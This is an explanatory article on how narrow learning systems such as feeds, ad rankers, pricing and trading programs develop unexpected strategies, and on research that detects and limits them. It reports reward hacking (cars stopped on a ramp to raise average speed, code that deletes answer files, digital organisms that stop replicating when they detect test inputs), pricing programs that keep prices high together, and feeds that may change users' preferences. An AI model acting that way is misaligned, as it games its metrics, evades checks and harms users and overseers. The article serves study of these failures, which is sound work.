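# How narrow AI systems develop unexpected strategies, and how these are detected and limited

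## What narrow adaptive systems are and how they learn

A narrow AI system is built to act in one domain through a fixed set of actions. Such systems rank posts in social media feeds, choose which adverts people see, set prices in online shops and place orders on stock exchanges. Many of them learn from feedback. The system acts and receives a score for how well the action did, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Designers choose the scoring method and the algorithm but not the resulting behaviour, which is sometimes something they never considered, such as keeping prices high alongside a competitor's software. Computer scientists and economists study how these unexpected strategies arise, whether they occur outside simulations, and how to find and limit them.

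Definitions differ over what makes a system narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review with representatives from 30 nations, defines narrow AI by its training and knowledge, as AI that learns one specific task and captures little beyond it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead focuses on the actions open to the system, which developers can restrict to a single domain such as driving a car. Defining narrowness by actions is more useful here, because large models now do limited jobs. The ranking model at the social network X is a transformer, the neural network design that also underlies chatbots, but according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, its job is to predict how a user will react to each candidate post. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines general-purpose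 AI by the wide range of tasks it can perform.

Four kinds of system show the range of narrow adaptive systems. The first is a news feed, which takes in a user's history, a pool of candidate posts and some context, such as the hour and the device. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a model estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts in descending order. The feed can only choose which posts to show and where to place them.

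In ad delivery, the learning component may not pick the adverts itself. At Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, a formula ranks adverts by adding expected revenue to a weighted sum of predicted clicks and purchases. It excludes any advert whose expected revenue falls below a floor, called the reserve price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning system that sets only the weights and the floor. For each ad request, the system uses details such as the user's age, gender, location and past activity to pick one of 1,000 combinations of settings.

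A pricing program reads recent prices and picks the next one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads all use algorithms. But firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, and some of it may not learn at all, so the clearest example is a simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set two pricing programs against each other, each with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round.

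The last of the four, a trading agent, reads market prices and its own holdings and places buy or sell orders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) uses the term "AI-powered trading" for algorithmic trading combined with reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from immediate or delayed rewards.

A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which a system picks an action in each situation. Even a system with few actions can have a very large number of possible policies. The simulated price-setter can face 225 situations (15 possible last prices of its own times 15 of its rival's) and has 15 actions in each, so the number of possible policies is 15 to the power of 225, which has 265 digits. That is too many to review one by one, and a learning algorithm is a way of searching them.

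### The learning loop

The search repeats four steps: the system observes a situation, takes an action, receives a score and updates itself. It then starts again with the next situation. Methods differ mainly in how they use the score to update the system.

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples paired with correct answers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, give the example of a spam filter that learns to reproduce the labels people have given to emails. News feeds mostly learn this way too. A model predicts engagement, the platform logs what users did, and engineers retrain the model on the newer log. Unlike the spam labels, this log depends on the system's own output, because users can only click on posts the feed has shown them. De Pasquale and colleagues call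 the resulting distortion exposure bias, and describe a feedback loop in which the system determines what users see and their reactions become new training data. Regular retraining thus turns the model's predictions into actions that affect what it learns next. This makes possible auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's incoming data that its own outputs cause.

A bandit algorithm explicitly treats its task as a choice among actions. The name comes from slot machines, because a gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to try them to find out which pays best. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also sees some features of the situation before it acts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of online advertising, where the features of the web page are the context, the choice of advert is the action and clicks are the reward. Bandit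 algorithms assume that an action affects the reward but not which situation comes next, and this matters a good deal for what they can learn. In the advertising example, the algorithm assumes that the advert it shows one visitor doesn't affect who arrives next.

In full reinforcement learning, an action may change the situations that follow, and the algorithm credits the action with rewards that arrive later. For example, a price cut today can change what a rival charges tomorrow, and a large buy order can move the price of the next trade. The algorithm can therefore learn strategies that give something up now for a gain several steps later.

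Researchers use these labels more loosely in practice than textbooks do. Yang and colleagues call their method deep reinforcement learning, but each learning episode lasts a single step and the algorithm counts only the immediate reward, so it is effectively a contextual bandit. (A system trained to maximise only the immediate reward is usually called myopic.) De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. The Pinterest system ran on live traffic, but a one-step system in a live experiment at one company is compatible with that description. A deployed system is better described by how many steps ahead its score covers than by the name of its method.

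### One update, worked through

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the simplest version the estimates sit in a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action, which for the price-setter in Calvano and colleagues comes to 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each round the algorithm changes one cell:

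Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q_old(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action just taken, r is the reward it brought and s′ is the situation that followed. The "max" term is the highest value in the row for s′, which is the current estimate of the most reward obtainable from s′ onwards. The new value is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one, which is the reward just received plus the estimate of future reward from s′.

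The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the new estimate gets. Hartline describes a trade-off for a related family of algorithms, in which a low rate keeps learning steady when payoffs are noisy but slows the discovery of good actions, and a high rate does the reverse. The main pricing experiment uses a rate of 0.15, so a cell's starting guess carries less than 4 percent of the weight after 20 updates.

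The discount factor, δ, sets how much weight the system gives to future rewards. At 0.95, a profit ten rounds away is worth about 60 percent of the same profit now. At 0, the system is myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward.

The third parameter, the exploration rate ε, is the probability that the program ignores its table and picks an action at random. It does not appear in the formula. The program needs some random choices because it never learns the value of an action it never tries. Calvano and colleagues started with purely random choices and reduced the rate over time. With the settings of their main experiment, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 percent after a million.

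Now some numbers. Suppose both sellers charged 1.80 last round, with a cost of 1 per unit. One seller's program cuts to 1.60 and the rival stays at 1.80. Under the study's demand formula the cut earns a profit of 0.363, where staying at 1.80 would have earned 0.327. Let the table's old value for cutting be 6.00 and the best entry in the next row be 5.60 (both invented for the example). Then:

Fresh estimate: 0.363 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.683

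New value: 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.683 = 5.952

Cutting was the more profitable move in that round, but its estimate fell because it led to a situation with poorer prospects. With δ at 0, those prospects drop out of the sum. The fresh estimate for cutting would be 0.363, against 0.327 for not cutting, and cutting would come to have the higher value in the table. A single round changes the estimates very little. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds before their choices settled.

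That much random behaviour is practical in a simulation but not in a business with real customers. Yang and colleagues limited random choices to at most 0.5 percent of ad requests. They sampled all 1,000 combinations of settings evenly, because when they tried the seemingly safer option of staying close to the settings already in use, the system got too few examples of unusual settings to learn well. Limiting exploration also limits which strategies a system can find, including good ones.

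### Why the score is a stand-in

The reward r has to be a number that is available soon after the action, but what a company wants is often not such a number. Designers therefore use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the company's goal and that training pushes the system to raise.

The gap between what a system is rewarded for and what its owner wants looks small for a price-setter, since the period's profit is close to what the seller cares about, but it is wide for a feed. Pinterest wants its users to keep coming back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are sparse, delayed and only partly due to earlier recommendations. The company's engineers instead rewarded behaviour within a session that shows up early and predicts whether people return. X's feed predicts 15 kinds of reaction,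 from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines them in a weighted formula, according to PPC Land. The European Commission makes a similar legal distinction between a system's objectives, which are internal to it, and its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind.

A proxy can also be built from other proxies. The reward in Pinterest's ad system adds up other models' predictions of clicks and sales, rather than actual clicks and sales, weighted by advertisers' bids and by coefficients that the team chose. Those coefficients affect the results. When Yang and colleagues ran a version whose reward was predicted revenue alone, revenue rose 0.23 percent over manual tuning, while the conversion rate (how often an advert led to a purchase or similar step) fell 6.29 percent. The revenue gain may well be noise, since a change of 0.16 percent on the same segment in the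 main test was not statistically significant. The unintended fall in conversions is harder to dismiss as noise.

### Unexpected strategies

An unexpected strategy is a learned pattern of behaviour that raises the system's score in a way its designers neither specified nor foresaw. A plain malfunction does not count, because it does not raise the score. Whether a strategy is unexpected depends on what the system's designers had thought of, and it need not be harmful. Yang and colleagues found a mild candidate when they examined the settings their system had learned. The system tended to set higher reserve prices for users with a record of purchases than for users with a record of clicks. They called this intriguing and hypothesised that advertisers value likely buyers more, so a higher floor brings in more revenue. The behaviour is sensible, but the system's builders explained it only after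 they had observed it.

Who can notice an unexpected strategy depends partly on when the system learns it. The programs in Calvano and colleagues learned to set high prices during training. The experimenters stopped each run once the programs' choices had held steady for 100,000 rounds, and could then examine the finished policies. A company that trains a system in simulation and freezes the result has the same opportunity to find unexpected strategies, if it looks for them.

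A strategy can first appear after deployment, when it affects customers. This can happen because the system keeps learning, a capacity that the European Commission calls adaptiveness and treats as an optional feature of AI systems. Yang and colleagues trained their system on randomly chosen settings, but in production it would need to learn from data it generated itself. They want monitoring for instability and drift before relying on that. A policy that has stopped learning can also produce unexpected results if its surroundings change. For example, a pricing rule that learned to respond to human competitors may earn its profits quite differently once those competitors install pricing programs. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by giving the live system and an archived copy the same input. Different outputs mean that the system has changed, while identical outputs with different consequences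 suggest that its surroundings have. A feed that engineers retrain every week is an intermediate case, because each version is fixed but the series of versions adapts.

Software can do surprising things without learning anything. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital built up unwanted share positions in about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server no longer had a working check for when a customer's order was complete, so it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. The program followed its instructions, with no score to improve and no updates from experience. The European Commission excludes software that runs solely on human-written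 rules from its definition of AI. Knight's fault lay in one block of obsolete code on one server, but a learned strategy has no comparable line to delete. In a Q-table, the strategy is spread over many cells, each of which only estimates what one action is worth in one situation.

A system also doesn't need to understand or intend a strategy to find it. The programs in Calvano and colleagues had no prior knowledge of the market, no instruction to keep prices up and no means of communicating. Each consisted of a table of 3,375 numbers, a rule for updating them and a rate of random choice that fell over time. The table represented the rival only by its last price, which helped select a row. A cell's value rose when its price was followed by good profits, and the program charged the price with the highest value.

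## Exploiting the gap between the metric and the goal

Search programs found unintended routes to high scores long before companies used learning systems to rank feeds and set prices. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures by digital evolution, in which a program copies candidates with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. He wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this and other first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, a program built to repair faulty sorting code passed its tests by making the code return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which the scoring function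 gave every candidate full marks. Charles Ofria tried to weed out digital organisms that replicated too fast by testing them in isolation, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs. The collection is a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs.

### Nine flawed metrics in four simulations

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its metric while doing worse on the goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this experimentally in four simulated tasks. For each task, they wrote a formula for the goal and used reinforcement learning to train systems on a metric that differed from it in a known way. They could then score every trained system on both the metric and the goal.

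In the traffic task, the system sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, and observes only the position and speed of its own cars and their neighbours. In the epidemic task, it receives daily test results from a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas, and tightens, loosens or keeps the social distancing rules. In the diabetes task, it reads a simulated patient's glucose level every five minutes and chooses an insulin dose. In the fourth task, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and earns points for destroying enemies.

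Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds. A misweighted metric includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration. A metric with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of journey time. A metric with a flaw of scope covers too small an area or period. For instance, a city that monitors speed only on its motorways may push traffic jams onto local streets.

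| Task | Flaw in the metric | Kind | Did the goal suffer? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
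| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

The last two columns show the effect of neural network size. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending on the task, and could therefore represent many more policies. In five of the nine cases, bigger networks did better on the metric and worse on the goal. In four of those five, performance on the goal dropped suddenly when networks passed a certain size and switched to a different kind of behaviour, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Results from networks below that size give little warning of the switch, so extrapolating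 from tests on small models is unreliable.

Changes other than network size also made the systems more capable. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration barely changed the metric but lowered performance on the goal. More testing of the population in the epidemic task had a similar but smaller effect. An operator watching only the metric would have missed the decline in both cases. In Riverraid, longer training on the metric that underweights smooth movement first raised both scores and then lowered the goal score, although the same kind of flaw had seemed harmless when only network size varied.

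Whether two of the five failures count as failures depends on whose goal one adopts. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules with few visible infections may provoke unrest, but a public health official might well call it a success. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices ($1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin), avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, yet the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive. That is a failure for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but many patients would choose the safer treatment. The traffic case is much harder to defend from any point of view.

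### The car on the ramp

In one case, automated cars had to merge from a ramp onto a busy motorway. The goal included a short average journey time, but the metric used average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp, so the other cars didn't have to slow down for them.

Some invented numbers show how stopping a car can pay. Suppose ten cars each have 3 km to drive, and that all of them travel at 25 metres per second if everyone merges:

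Average speed: 25 m/s

Average journey: 3,000 ÷ 25 = 120 seconds

Now hold one car on the ramp for 600 seconds, which lets the other nine travel at 30 metres per second. The held car then makes the trip at that speed too:

Average speed during the wait: (9 × 30 + 0) ÷ 10 = 27 m/s

Average journey: (9 × 100 + 700) ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

The metric improves by 8 percent while the average journey gets a third longer. A wait of just over 200 seconds makes the average journey longer, but the average speed is 27 whether the held car waits for a minute or an hour. Speed can't fall below zero, so a stopped car lowers the average by a fixed amount at each moment, but there is no limit to how much time its passengers can lose. If the metric covered only the motorway, the held car would not be counted and the average would be 30.

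### Does it matter that the flaws were deliberate?

Pan and colleagues chose to build the flaws into the metrics, so five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often deployed systems fail. A sceptic might even say that the experiment shows only that bad metrics give bad results.

Average speed is not an obviously bad metric for automated cars meant to shorten commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers picture some ordinary range of behaviour and choose a metric that tracks the goal within it. When they simulated automated cars that drove much as people do, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. The correlation broke down once a learning system optimised for speed. They define reward hacking by this pattern. The metric must correlate with the goal under some base policy, such as normal driving, and optimising the metric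 must achieve the goal less well than the base policy did. The first condition excludes metrics that were never reasonable.

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between metric and goal, using policies from early in training and from the point where the metric peaked. It was positive in most cases, even where the goal suffered, but negative in the merging task when the metric was average speed. A correlation measured under one policy is therefore weak evidence about the correlation under another. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists several ways the correlation can change. Factors that hardly matter in ordinary conditions may dominate after heavy optimisation, as waiting time does on the ramp. The system's actions may also break the causal link behind the correlation, for example when a recommender gets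 more clicks by changing what its users want.

In the game Riverraid, one metric rewarded the plane for staying in the air and penalised it for shooting, while the goal was the ordinary game score, which rewards destroying enemies. Larger networks still did better on both, because they flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. A visibly wrong metric can therefore be harmless if doing well on it requires the same skill as the goal. However, some agents found a bug that nobody had planted, which froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran on. These agents scored very well on the metric because the plane survived without shooting.

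A language model asked to write a good metric can still produce a poor one. In a more recent experiment, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write reward functions for the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks. They scored each function by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the goal's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For a glucose goal centred on health risk, the average score was 0.16 with no description of the goal, 0.27 with the kind of description a careful person might write, and 0.21 with a description drawn from the goal's own code. With three attempts each, these differences are well within random variation. When the traffic goal was simply average speed, the same two kinds of description gave scores of 0.94 and 1.00. So the model could turn a simple goal into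 code, but often failed when the goal involved trade-offs. A poor ranking doesn't prove that a trained system would exploit the error.

### The unethical optimization principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, give a statistical reason to expect trouble even when bad strategies are rare. They consider a system that looks for the most profitable strategy, for instance in pricing insurance. By "unethical" they mean a strategy that customers, regulators or others might punish if they understood it, through fines or boycotts for example. The system's estimate of profit leaves that penalty out. For a strategy s:

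T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

T is the true return, A the apparent return that the system maximises, C the expected penalty, which is zero for ethical strategies, and Q any other error in the estimate. For example, a trading system's apparent profit from spoofing (placing orders it will cancel, to mislead other traders) would leave out the fine. The time the car loses on the ramp is a similar omission, although nobody fines the system for it.

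Let η be the share of all available strategies that are unethical and p the probability that the system picks one. Beale and colleagues define an unethical odds ratio, Υ (capital upsilon), which compares the odds after optimisation with the odds of a random pick:

Υ = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [η ÷ (1 − η)]

If 5 percent of strategies are unethical and Υ is 10, the system picks an unethical one about 35 percent of the time. If regulation cuts the share to 1 percent and Υ stays at 10, the system still picks an unethical one about 9 percent of the time.

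The ratio exceeds 1 on the assumption that ethical and unethical strategies have equal average returns after any penalties. The unethical ones must then have higher average returns before penalties, which A excludes. Their apparent returns will usually also be more spread out, because penalties vary. Under the principle, a system maximising apparent return is "disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy" unless its objective allows for the risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the equal-returns assumption. If most unethical strategies earned poor returns even before any penalty, their higher average would disappear, although a wider spread could still give some of them the highest apparent returns.

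The size of Υ depends on how common extremely high returns are. In one example, returns are normally distributed, so extremes are very rare, and unethical strategies have the same average return as ethical ones but a 20 percent wider spread. If 5 percent of all strategies are unethical, they make up about a fifth of those with returns more than three standard deviations above the average (measured by the ethical spread), and about three quarters of those more than five above. The more strategies a system tries, the more extreme the return on its best find will be. For normal returns, Υ therefore grows without limit, and the chance of an unethical choice approaches certainty.

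With fat-tailed returns, where extreme values are much more common, an exceptional ethical strategy can still beat the unethical ones. For the Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails, Beale and colleagues derive a finite limit:

Υ* = (1 + γ)^ν

Here γ is the extra spread of unethical returns (0.2 for 20 percent) and ν describes the tail, with lower values meaning fatter tails. At ν = 7, an extra spread of 5 percent gives a ratio of about 1.4, and an extra spread of 50 percent gives about 17. If 5 percent of strategies are unethical, the chance of picking one would then be about 7 percent in the first case and 47 percent in the second. A higher average return without extra spread does not change this limit.

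With normally distributed returns, the probability approaches certainty slowly. In numerical experiments Υ grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from a thousand strategies to a million would about double it. The basic model draws strategies independently and at random, while a learning algorithm moves step by step through similar policies. The 265-digit number of policies open to the simulated price-setter therefore overstates the effective size of its search. Beale and colleagues call their model deliberately oversimplified and warn against trusting precise estimates from it. But bad strategies may often lie close to good ones. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in the preprint of *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, remark that someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable and unethical.

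By this principle, an auditor who ranks a sample of strategies by apparent return and inspects the top few should find far more unethical ones than a random check would. The share found at the top can also be used to roughly estimate the share among all strategies. If 30 of the top 100 are unethical and Υ is 10, the overall share is about 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 10 + 0.3), or 4 percent.

### Detecting a bad policy without seeing the goal

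An audit of that kind needs people who can recognise a bad strategy. Pan and colleagues tried to automate the job with a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, a fairly small network with acceptable results, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the goal. The benchmark has 74 policies across five tasks. One researcher labelled 38 of them problematic based on their scores on the goal, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

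The baseline detectors measure how differently an unknown policy and a trusted policy act. They run the unknown policy and, at regular steps, calculate the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation, using one of two standard measures, Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger. The detector's score is either the average or the range of these distances over the run. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would get 50.

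| Task and flaw | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighting | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, scope | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging, speed for journey time | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector did badly on at least one task, and the best detector differed by task. An operator who doesn't know what is wrong with the metric wouldn't know which detector to use. The samples are also small. The epidemic task has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, and the best detector put 37 of them in the right order.

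A deeper problem is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how much harm it does, so a policy that served the goal much better would also look suspicious. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors in training to steer systems away from bad behaviour, but point out that the detector would then have to withstand a system optimising against it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

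Laidlaw and colleagues put a similar comparison into training. Their method subtracts a penalty from the metric when the new policy encounters situations and takes actions at different rates from the base policy. Comparing actions alone can miss a lot, because a small change in behaviour may lead to very different situations later. With the penalty, the trained systems did better on the hidden goal in all of the environments tested. The penalty has to be stronger when the metric correlates more weakly with the goal.

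*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows the limits of this approach in small grid worlds. For each of ten training runs, it checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true goal above both the original safe policy and a policy that exploited the metric. In many cases, none did. The penalty has to be weak enough to allow the real improvement and strong enough to rule out the exploit, and no strength does both if the exploit scores higher than the real improvement without straying further from the safe policy.

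Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible goal that has a given correlation r with the metric under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose worst result across those goals is best. The resulting formula weights the metric by r and a penalty for departing from the reference policy by √(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 these weights are 0.90 and 0.44, and at r = 0.3 they are 0.30 and 0.95. The method beat that of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case results, which it was designed to improve, and stayed competitive on the actual goal. It still needs a value for r, which nobody can measure directly while the goal is hidden.

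### Repairing the metric

A different response is to correct the metric. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on a designer's flawed metric. They pair its runs with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human driving, and collect judgements of which run in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction from these judgements, which is added to the original metric, and the cycle repeats.

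The learning rule favours small, targeted corrections. Where the original metric ranks a pair of runs correctly, the rule pushes the correction towards zero. Where the metric gets the order wrong, it tends to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better one's. In the traffic case, this should reduce the reward for sitting on the ramp and leave the rest of the speed metric mostly unchanged. If the correction raises the better run's score instead, the system may simply copy the reference policy. When the researchers removed the rule in a grid world about watering tomatoes, the system went only to the tomatoes that the reference policy watered.

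The researchers tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks and on the tomato world. Their glucose task reverses the one in Pan and colleagues, with cost as the flawed metric and health as the goal. After two rounds of correction, the method did better than every alternative on three of the four tasks and tied on traffic with a method that learns a metric from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks, and it worked about as well when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

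These results required 361 judgements per round for traffic, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the epidemic. Experts would have been too expensive, so a simulation made all the judgements by applying the goal formula with some random error. For the epidemic task, a person would have to compare runs of 192 decisions each, thousands of times. Performance fell in the tomato world when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which meant that a pair previously judged correctly 90 percent of the time was judged correctly only 75 percent of the time.

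The original metric also has to contain some useful information. The method did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world when it started from a random metric. A repaired metric is still a proxy, and in the glucose task, training on it for much longer eventually made the patient's results worse. The researchers advise training a new system on a repaired metric for only as long as the systems were trained during the repair.

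The 2026 study that tested Gemini's reward functions tries to reduce the effort further by collecting judgements before any system has run. In its method, language models propose a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown, and a judge then compares imagined outcomes. With Gemini as the judge, using the realistic description, agreement with the health-centred glucose goal rose from 0.27 to 0.85. On the traffic goal that combines speed with safe distances, agreement reached only 0.20 even with the most detailed description, compared with 0.17 when the model was simply asked to write the metric. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tried the method with human judges, who would have to compare some physically impossible outcomes.

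## Changing the users whose behaviour is being predicted

A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting its users better or by changing them until they are easier to predict. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that social media feeds change their users in this way. His 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, says that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the feed therefore pushes users towards extremes. He repeated the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) and said he would expect polarisation even from politically neutral algorithms.

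A feed scored on clicks gains from users who reliably click on something it can supply. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but adds nothing to the score. Suppose one reader clicks on half of all articles, whatever their politics, and another clicks on 90 percent of articles from one political side and on nothing else. Out of every hundred well-chosen articles, the feed gets 50 clicks from the first reader and 90 from the second, so it would raise its score by making the first reader more like the second.

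It is less clear whether a learning algorithm would learn to make that profit. According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would, but current ones probably don't, because changing what people want is hard and the gain may be tiny compared with random noise and the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing someone's preferences from giving them information. A person who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos even though their preferences haven't changed. Russell told the Senate that the evidence came from theoretical analysis and simulations, and that secrecy at social media companies prevented large-scale experiments.

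### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that a system causes in its own incoming data. In a news feed, the mix of users may change, for example when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. The same users may also start clicking on different things, for example because a false story seems more believable to people who have seen it before. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

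Research on performative prediction studies predictions that affect what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which engineers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate forecasting doesn't guarantee the best score in such a loop. In one example, a predictor that stays close to 50 percent is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it forecasts. But predicting 0 or 1 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.01, because the prediction makes the matching outcome more likely. This supports Russell's claim that changing people can improve a system's score, but it doesn't show that an ordinary training method would find a way to do it.

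Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

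For example, an image classifier would score higher if it memorised the answers to its final test. Engineers keep the test out of the training data, which hides the incentive without removing it. A feed may also have an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. If its learning algorithm counts only the immediate result of each recommendation, and not whether the audience becomes more predictable later, this incentive should stay hidden. A system may not pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away. In these terms, according to the forum post, Russell's incentive is present, but current systems probably don't pursue it.

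A hidden incentive can become a problem when engineers change the learning algorithm. They may do so for purely technical reasons, such as faster training, and reveal an incentive they didn't know was there.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which algorithms reveal hidden incentives. The environments are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

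In the supervised learning test, the system predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for any single round is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one every round raises its error from 1 to 1.25 but eliminates the error on the other, so the total falls to 1.25. A learner that reduces only the current round's error should never learn to do this, because moving away from zero always increases the current round's average error.

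The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous action. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the program did last round, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the discounted value of the next by δ, so it gives the higher total when δ is greater than 1/2.

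The researchers set δ to 0, which should make the program myopic and lead it to defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the program gives up reward now to improve its own future circumstances. A feed would do the same if it gave up clicks today to turn the user into someone who clicks more tomorrow.

### How population-based training reveals the incentive

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which tunes learning systems automatically. This method trains many learners in parallel and ranks them at regular intervals. It then replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the prisoner's dilemma test, each learner still learned only from immediate rewards, and the ranking used only the reward from the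 last round of each interval. Even so, large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate.

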